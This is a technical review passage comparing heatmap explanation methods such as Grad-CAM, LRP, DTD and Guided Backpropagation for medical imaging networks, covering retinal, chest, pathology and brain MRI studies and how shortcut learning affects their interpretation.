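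Chance and the way the images were prepared may explain part of these high percentages. If partial agreement means a difference of one step, two grades picked at random would agree fully or partly 78% of the time. The researchers had also used a separate network to isolate the lesion from surrounding skin, which left little background for a map to highlight by mistake.

### What the rankings have in common

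The table lists the studies that compared several methods. A method can rank first simply because its strongest competitor was not tested, so the last column matters.

| Study | Reference | Network | Best result | Main methods missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Van Craenendonck and colleagues | Lesions in retinal photographs | VGG16, InceptionV3, ResNet50 | Grad-CAM on the first two, Guided Backpropagation on ResNet50 | DTD |
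| Ayhan and colleagues, photographs | Lesions in retinal photographs | ResNet50, InceptionV3 | Guided Backpropagation and SmoothGrad | Grad-CAM |
| Ayhan and colleagues, OCT | Fluid in retinal scans | ResNet50, InceptionV3 | Guided Backpropagation, DTD and five LRP versions | Grad-CAM |
| Singh and colleagues | Ratings by 14 clinicians | Inception-v3 | DTD | Grad-CAM |
| Saporta and colleagues | Findings on chest X-rays | DenseNet121, ResNet152, Inception-v4 | Grad-CAM | Guided Backpropagation, DTD |
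| Alam and colleagues | Findings on chest X-rays | DenseNet-121 | Grad-CAM by IoU, LRP by hit rate for five of ten findings | Guided Backpropagation, DTD |
| Hathalia and colleagues | Whole lungs | Small convolutional network | Several LRP versions, nearly tied | Grad-CAM, Guided Backpropagation |
| Krebs and colleagues | Cancer in prostate tissue | VGG-16 | Grad-CAM++ and HiResCAM | Guided Backpropagation, DTD |
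| Manz and colleagues | Ratings by 15 pathologists | ResNeXt101 | Grad-CAM++ | LRP, DTD |
| Giavina-Bianchi and colleagues | Grades by two dermatologists | EfficientNetB6 | Grad-CAM | Guided Backpropagation, LRP, DTD |

Grad-CAM or a close relative came first in all six studies that included one, except for ResNet50 in the retinal study and the hit rates in *SHAMSUL*. But only two of the six also tested Guided Backpropagation, and none tested DTD under that name. The study of retinal photographs comes closest to a direct comparison. The LRP version chosen for ResNet50 in that study used the z+ rule, and Guided Backpropagation outperformed both that version and Grad-CAM.

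Guided Backpropagation's good results come from studies of retinal images. Many retinal lesions are small and sharply outlined, which suits a method that highlights edges. The retinal tasks also gave little chance for errors from highlighting the same features regardless of class, because the networks in the two studies of photographs only graded one disease or detected whether it was present. In prostate tissue, where cells and glands create edges almost everywhere, pathologists ranked the method fourth out of five.

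The choice of LRP rule seems to matter more than whether a method belongs to the LRP family. Clinicians much preferred the positive-only maps of DTD to maps from the basic and ε rules. DTD did not show this advantage when Ayhan and colleagues removed the negative signs, enlarged the highlighted areas and compared the maps with outlines. In the one study that tested composite LRP on a VGG-16 against a pathologist's outlines, it matched them less well than the CAM methods did.

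The most consistent pattern is that coarse maps do relatively well on large or diffuse findings and badly on small ones, where a fine map can have the advantage. We would expect this from how the methods work. Network choice can matter as much as the method, since moving Grad-CAM from a DenseNet to a ViT reduced its hits by a third. None of these studies tested Grad-CAM, Guided Backpropagation and DTD on the same networks and outlines, with the same processing and several thresholds, as researchers would need to do to separate these effects.

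## Known disease patterns in brain scans and what agreement proves

Many brain diseases leave no single lesion for a clinician to outline. Alzheimer's disease, for example, shrinks tissue in much of the brain, especially in the temporal lobes and the hippocampus, a small structure inside each temporal lobe that is important for memory. Researchers therefore compare heatmaps of brain scans with a disease's known effects on the brain. The reference is often the size of a region or a list of affected regions, but *Quantifying Deep Learning Interpretability in Alzheimer's Disease Research* (Wang, Honnorat and colleagues, 2025) uses a map from a large meta-analysis. Like comparisons with clinicians' marks, these measure plausibility, but researchers often go further and treat agreement as evidence that the network has learned the disease.

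### Relevance and the size of the hippocampus

*Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation for Explaining Deep Neural Network Decisions* (Böhle, Eitel and colleagues, 2019) compared LRP with Guided Backpropagation on 969 MRI scans of 193 Alzheimer's patients and 151 healthy people. The scans came from the Alzheimer's Disease Neuroimaging Initiative (ADNI), a large research collection. A small three-dimensional network classified 87.96% of the test scans correctly. The study mainly used the z+ rule for LRP and explained the Alzheimer's score for every scan, including those of healthy people.

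LRP and Guided Backpropagation both highlighted regions that shrink in Alzheimer's disease, including the hippocampus. LRP assigned much more relevance to patients' scans than to those of healthy people, while the average Guided Backpropagation maps of the two groups looked similar. Böhle and colleagues conclude that LRP is better at showing the evidence for the disease in a particular person.

Some of this difference follows from conservation. If total relevance equals the Alzheimer's score, a patient scoring 0.9 has nine times as much relevance as a healthy person scoring 0.1. Even if the hippocampus received 5% of the total in both, its relevance would be 0.045 in the patient and 0.005 in the healthy person.

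Guided Backpropagation gave its highest values for misclassified scans, mostly those of healthy people whom the network classified as patients. Böhle and colleagues suggest that the network classified these scans with low confidence, so small changes could easily alter its output. We would expect this if the maps start from the probability instead of the logit. With two classes, the derivative of the probability p with respect to the difference between the logits is p(1 − p), which is 0.25 at p = 0.5 but only 0.09 at p = 0.9.

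Comparing patients with each other is more informative because they all have the same diagnosis. Among correctly classified patients, those with a smaller hippocampus had more LRP relevance there, with a correlation of −0.56. For Guided Backpropagation, the correlation was 0.10, which is consistent with no relationship. The LRP correlation weakened to −0.36 when Böhle and colleagues gave negative contributions more weight by using α2β1. Differences in total relevance could still affect these results, but only to a limited extent, because every correctly classified patient has a score between 0.5 and 1.

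Dyrba, Hanzig and colleagues (2021) reported a stronger relationship in *Improving 3D convolutional neural network comprehensibility via interactive visualization of relevance maps*. They trained a network on scans of 663 people, including some with mild cognitive impairment, which often precedes Alzheimer's. They used composite LRP, with the z+ rule in convolutional layers and the ε rule in fully connected ones. In one of three groups outside the training data, the correlation between hippocampal relevance and hippocampal volume was −0.87. This group included healthy people as well as patients, which makes a strong correlation easier to obtain.

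Hippocampal volume also had a correlation of −0.62 with the relevance of the whole brain, so part of this relationship reflects how much relevance each person's scan received in total. The correlation varied considerably between networks, from −0.88 to −0.44 across the ten that Dyrba and colleagues trained on different parts of the data.

The comparison is also less independent than it seems, because Dyrba and colleagues calculated hippocampal volume from the same processed scans they gave the network. A map that only marked the low values in these scans would correlate strongly with volume, whether or not the network used the hippocampus.

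They also ran a more direct test on the scan of one healthy person. They moved a 30-millimetre cube through the scan, halved the values inside it to imitate shrinkage, and recorded the network's output at each position. The probability of disease rose in much the same regions that the average relevance maps highlighted. This is some evidence that the maps are faithful to the network, but it comes from a single scan.

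The network separated Alzheimer's patients from healthy people about as well as hippocampal volume alone did. In the three outside groups, the AUC (the probability that a random patient would score higher than a random healthy person) was 0.91, 0.95 and 0.95 for the network and 0.92, 0.93 and 0.94 for the volume. These results are consistent with a network that relies mainly on the hippocampus, but a network could reach the same accuracy in other ways.

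The 2021 study tested only LRP. The evidence on Grad-CAM comes from an earlier study, *Comparison of CNN Visualization Methods to Aid Model Interpretability* (Dyrba, Pallath and Marzban, 2020), which applied several methods to slices through the temporal lobe. All the methods except Grad-CAM gave visually similar maps, which differed mainly in how much negative relevance they showed. Grad-CAM's maps were coarse and lost most of the regional detail.

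### Ten networks trained in the same way

In *Testing the robustness of attribution methods for convolutional neural networks*, Eitel and Ritter (2019) tested whether networks with the same design and training data produce heatmaps that highlight the same regions. They trained ten networks to recognize Alzheimer's disease, using the same settings but different random starting weights. The networks' balanced accuracy, which is the average of the accuracies for patients and healthy people, ranged from 83.06% to 90.12%.

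The average Guided Backpropagation maps differed visibly between the ten networks. Only some highlighted the hippocampus, while nearly all highlighted the edges of the brain. The maps from the other methods varied in similar ways.

Eitel and Ritter then ranked the brain's regions in three ways: by total score, by average score per voxel (a three-dimensional pixel), and by the ratio of the total score in patients to the total in healthy people. For each ranking, they measured how many of the top ten regions two networks had in common. The table gives the average overlap in percent.

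| Method | Total score | Score per voxel | Patients relative to healthy people |
|---|---|---|---|
| LRP | 96.8 | 88.4 | 78.0 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 96.6 | 80.6 | 68.6 |
| Occlusion | 84.6 | 74.2 | 67.8 |
| Gradient × Input | 72.6 | 69.0 | 46.4 |

LRP and Guided Backpropagation were the most consistent of the four methods. But a high overlap for total scores is easy to achieve, because large regions such as the white matter and the cerebellum have the highest totals. A map that gave every voxel the same value would have an overlap of 100%. LRP had a clearer lead in the comparison with healthy people, which is a harder test.

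Eitel and Ritter prefer methods that give similar maps after each training run. But if the networks learned different features, faithful maps should differ too. There is some evidence that networks do learn different features. The review *Interpretability of Machine Learning Methods Applied to Neuroimaging* (2022) describes an experiment in which Thibeau-Sutre and colleagues searched for the changes that would make a network classify a patient as healthy. Retraining the network changed which regions they had to alter, even though its performance stayed the same.

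A method can also give consistent maps across networks because the maps mostly follow the scan, which stays the same. Guided Backpropagation can reproduce much of an image even when a network's weights are random, so its consistency across training runs is weak evidence that it describes the networks well.

Studies that agree can also be less independent than they look. *Applications of interpretable deep learning in neuroimaging*, another review, reports that three studies of Alzheimer's disease all found the hippocampus and other parts of the temporal lobe important. Two of them, by Böhle and colleagues and by Eitel and Ritter, used nearly identical networks and the same number of scans from the same 344 ADNI participants.

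### Lesions in multiple sclerosis

Multiple sclerosis leaves lesions that appear as bright spots in the white matter on a type of MRI scan called FLAIR. In *Uncovering convolutional neural network decisions for diagnosing multiple sclerosis on conventional MRI*, Eitel, Soehler and colleagues (2019) trained networks on the FLAIR scans of 76 patients and 71 healthy people, keeping 15% of the scans for testing. They did not give the networks the lesion locations. They made the heatmaps with the ε rule, using a very small ε.

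The lesions took up 0.41% of the scanned volume in the training data but received 5.15% of the positive relevance in the test scans, about 13 times their share of the volume. In patients alone, they received 9.71%. This agrees well with medical knowledge, although more than 90% of the positive relevance fell outside the lesions. Some of it went to the thalamus, a deep brain region that multiple sclerosis is known to affect.

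The maps also conflicted with medical knowledge in one respect. Lesions beside the rear part of the ventricles, the fluid-filled spaces inside the brain, had high positive relevance, while lesions beside the front part or away from the ventricles often had no relevance or negative relevance. The network may have learned that the rear lesions were a more reliable sign. But the ε rule can also produce both positive and negative scores when contributions nearly cancel, so an individual lesion's negative score is hard to interpret.

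Eitel and colleagues got very similar maps with Gradient × Input and took this as support for the LRP maps. The support is weak because the ε rule with a tiny ε is nearly the same as Gradient × Input in a ReLU network, and their network used an activation function similar to the ReLU.

The maps depended on what the network had learned. With random weights, only scattered voxels had any relevance, and their scores were tiny. A network trained only on the multiple sclerosis scans reached a balanced accuracy of 71.23%. One that had first learned to recognize Alzheimer's disease from 921 ADNI scans reached 87.04%, and the same heatmap method showed more clearly defined clusters for it.

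To find out what a network could use besides lesions, Eitel and colleagues replaced the lesions with the average brightness of nearby healthy tissue and trained a new network. Balanced accuracy fell to 70.15%. The new network still recognized 92% of the patients but correctly classified fewer than half of the healthy people. Relevance moved to the corpus callosum, which connects the two halves of the brain, and to other regions with few lesions.

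These may be real signs of the disease, as Eitel and colleagues suggest. But the patients were also about five years older on average than the healthy people, so the network might have used signs of age. It might also have used the filled-in patches, because patients had far more of them.

### Why ignoring the class may do little harm here

As Sixt and colleagues suggested, maps that ignore the class may do little harm for Alzheimer's scans. In a photograph of a zebra and an elephant, such a map highlights the wrong animal as well as the right one. In a brain scan, the same region can support either class, because a shrunken hippocampus is evidence for Alzheimer's and a full-sized one is evidence against it. A map can therefore correctly highlight the hippocampus without any information about the class. If a disease affects the whole brain, there is also little unrelated tissue for the map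 to highlight by mistake.

A positive-only map still cannot show whether a region counts for or against a diagnosis. Suppose a patient's shrunken hippocampus adds 4 to the Alzheimer's logit and a well-preserved frontal lobe subtracts 1. The map may show both regions in red, and a doctor might conclude that both had shrunk.

The problem would be more serious in a network that distinguishes between several dementias, a use Dyrba and colleagues hope for. Alzheimer's disease and frontotemporal dementia both shrink parts of the brain. A map would help to choose between them only if it showed which shrunken regions supported which diagnosis.

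### What agreement says about the network

A network can classify scans correctly by using a shortcut, a feature that goes along with the diagnosis in its training data but is not a sign of the disease. The best-known example comes from photographs, where a classifier recognized horses by a watermark instead of by the animal. Whether a heatmap would reveal a shortcut depends on whether it is faithful or merely follows the structure of the image, which gives four cases:

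| | Faithful map | Map that follows image structure |
|---|---|---|
| **Network uses diseased tissue** | Highlights the tissue, so agreement is correct | May highlight the tissue, but only by coincidence |
| **Network uses a shortcut** | Highlights the shortcut, so disagreement exposes it | May still highlight the tissue, so agreement hides the shortcut |

Suppose 80 of 100 networks use the diseased tissue and the other 20 use a shortcut. Suppose also that a faithful map agrees with medical knowledge for 90% of the networks that use the tissue and 10% of those that use a shortcut. Then 74 maps agree, 72 from networks that use the tissue and 2 from networks that use a shortcut. Agreement therefore raises our confidence that a network uses the tissue from 80% to 72/74, or 97%.

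Now suppose that a map follows image structure and agrees with medical knowledge 70% of the time for both kinds of network. It agrees for 56 of the 80 networks that use the tissue and 14 of the 20 that use a shortcut. Of these 70 networks, 80% use the tissue, the same share as among all 100, so agreement is no evidence that a network uses the tissue. A researcher could easily overlook this, because the two methods agree with medical knowledge almost equally often, in 74 and 70 cases out of 100.

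Agreement multiplies the odds that a network uses the tissue by the ratio of the two agreement rates. A faithful map has a ratio of 90 to 10, which raises the odds from 4 to 1 to 36 to 1, while a map with a ratio of 1 leaves them unchanged. If we thought a method was equally likely to produce either kind of map, the average agreement rates would be 80% and 40%, and agreement would raise the odds only to 8 to 1, a probability of 89%. Such uncertainty is common, since Rahman and colleagues observe that brain-imaging researchers often choose a heatmap method without considering its weaknesses.

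Even a faithful map is less informative if a shortcut lies in the same place as the disease. If maps matched the known disease pattern for 50% of the networks that use a shortcut instead of 10%, agreement would raise our confidence to 88% instead of 97%. Agreement is also less informative if researchers try several methods or settings and keep the map that looks most medically sensible, because they would probably find agreement for any network.

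### Training a network to look inside the brain

In *Interpretable brain disease classification and relevance-guided deep learning*, Tinauer, Heber and colleagues (2022) found heatmaps that disagreed with the known disease pattern. They trained networks on 264 scans of 128 Alzheimer's patients and 378 scans of 290 healthy people, and made DTD maps. With whole-head scans, the highest relevance was in the scalp and skull. When the researchers removed the scalp and skull with software, a standard step called skull-stripping, the highest relevance moved to the edges of the brain.

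Tinauer and colleagues then used the maps to steer the training. Ordinary training minimizes a loss, a number that measures how wrong the network's predictions are. They subtracted the relevance inside the brain from this number. If the total relevance is 1 and 0.4 of it is inside the brain, the loss falls by 0.4, and if 0.9 is inside, it falls by 0.9. Because the total is fixed, any relevance that moves into the brain must come from outside it.

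The table gives the average balanced accuracy in percent. Registration means aligning each scan with a standard brain, either by moving and rotating the whole scan (linear) or by also warping it locally (nonlinear).

| Registration | Whole head | Skull-stripped | Whole head with guided training |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.3 | 77.7 | 80.7 |
| Linear | 74.3 | 79.5 | 86.2 |
| Nonlinear | 77.6 | 82.1 | 83.5 |

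After guided training, the relevant areas lay deep in the brain, next to the ventricles. The maps were much more focused, with the top 10% of voxels holding about 75% of the relevance, compared with 35% for skull-stripped scans and 20% for whole heads.

The maps agree with anatomy partly because training rewarded relevance inside the brain, and Tinauer and colleagues selected guided networks that had at least 90% of their relevance there. Its location next to the ventricles is more informative, since the reward was the same everywhere in the brain. But relevance near the brain's surface can spread outside the brain as it is propagated back to the voxels, so the training may also have favoured deep locations.

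The higher accuracy is better evidence that the networks themselves changed. Guided training was 6 to 12 percentage points more accurate than ordinary training with whole heads, but only 1 to 7 points more accurate than skull-stripping. Results varied by several points between splits of the data. The accuracies may also be somewhat too high, because Tinauer and colleagues selected the models on the same scans they used to measure accuracy. A simple statistical model based on just three brain volumes reached 82.0%.

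Neither the maps nor the accuracies prove that the guided networks did not use the scalp. DTD passes on only positive contributions, so a network could use the scalp as evidence against a diagnosis without the map showing it. Tinauer and colleagues also could not tell which features near the ventricles the networks used. The possibilities they list are enlarged ventricles, small areas of white-matter damage, iron deposits and traces of contrast agent. If the networks used contrast agent, they would be relying on a shortcut, even though the map would highlight a medically plausible place.

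### The edge left by skull-stripping

Skull-stripping prevents the network from using the scalp as a shortcut, but it creates an artificial edge around the brain. A heatmap that highlights this edge is hard to interpret because the outer layer of the brain also shrinks in Alzheimer's disease. The heatmap would agree with medical knowledge whether the network had used the shrinkage or the artificial edge.

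Tinauer, Sackl and colleagues (2025) investigated this in *Skull-stripping induces shortcut learning in MRI-based Alzheimer's disease classification*, using 990 ADNI scans of patients and 990 of healthy people of similar age and sex. They made heatmaps and also altered the scans. In some versions, they made every voxel black or white depending on whether its brightness was above a threshold, which removed the contrast between grey and white matter but kept the outlines. They trained up to 30 networks on each version.

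| Scan | Full brightness range | Black and white, low threshold | Black and white, middle threshold | Black and white, high threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole head | 71.1 | 62.5 | 72.7 | 78.0 |
| Skull-stripped | 81.6 | 78.1 | 79.6 | 81.6 |

The table gives the average accuracy in percent. With skull-stripped scans, the networks did equally well on ordinary images and on black-and-white ones with a high threshold, so they did not need the fine differences in brightness. The LRP maps for these two versions correlated moderately, between 0.51 and 0.58. Their correlations with the maps for whole heads were at most 0.23.

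Tinauer and colleagues conclude that the networks relied on brain contours created by skull-stripping, which they call a shortcut. There is good evidence that the networks used contours, but it is less certain that this was a shortcut. The thresholds were meant to preserve the pattern of shrinkage, so the black-and-white scans still contained real signs of Alzheimer's. With the high threshold, the networks also reached 78.0% on whole heads, where skull-stripping could not have helped. Much of the useful information may therefore have come from the brain's true shape and volume, and less from the edge created by skull-stripping.

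The heatmaps could not have settled this question because they were computed with the z+ rule, which tends to follow strong structures in an image. The edge of a skull-stripped brain is one of the strongest. The same problem affects the earlier finding of relevance in the scalp, because fat under the skin is very bright on this type of scan. In both studies, comparing differently processed scans provides evidence that the heatmaps alone could not.

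### What a disagreeing map can reveal

A faithful map can be more useful when it disagrees with medical knowledge than when it agrees. In the invented example, a faithful map disagrees for 8 of the networks that use the tissue and 18 of those that use a shortcut, so disagreement raises the probability of a shortcut from 20% to 69%. If the map follows image structure instead, the probability stays at 20%.

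When a faithful map disagrees with the medical reference, the reference might be incomplete. In multiple sclerosis, relevance outside the lesions included the thalamus, a plausible sign of the disease. A researcher who compared the map only with lesion outlines would have counted this as an error.

A map that doesn't match the known disease pattern is therefore best treated as a reason to test a particular region. One way is to remove the suspected feature and retrain the network, as Eitel and colleagues did with the lesions, although this tests a new network instead of the original one.

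Testing the original network requires changing its input without making the scan look unnatural. *Interpretability of Machine Learning Methods Applied to Neuroimaging* describes the swap test of Nigri and colleagues, which replaces a patch of the scan with the same patch from a reference scan. The test suits brain scans because registration puts each part of the brain in roughly the same place in every scan. Researchers who suspected that the network was using the scalp as a shortcut could replace the scalp in a patient's scan with a healthy person's. If the Alzheimer's score fell sharply while the brain stayed the same, the network would have been using the scalp.
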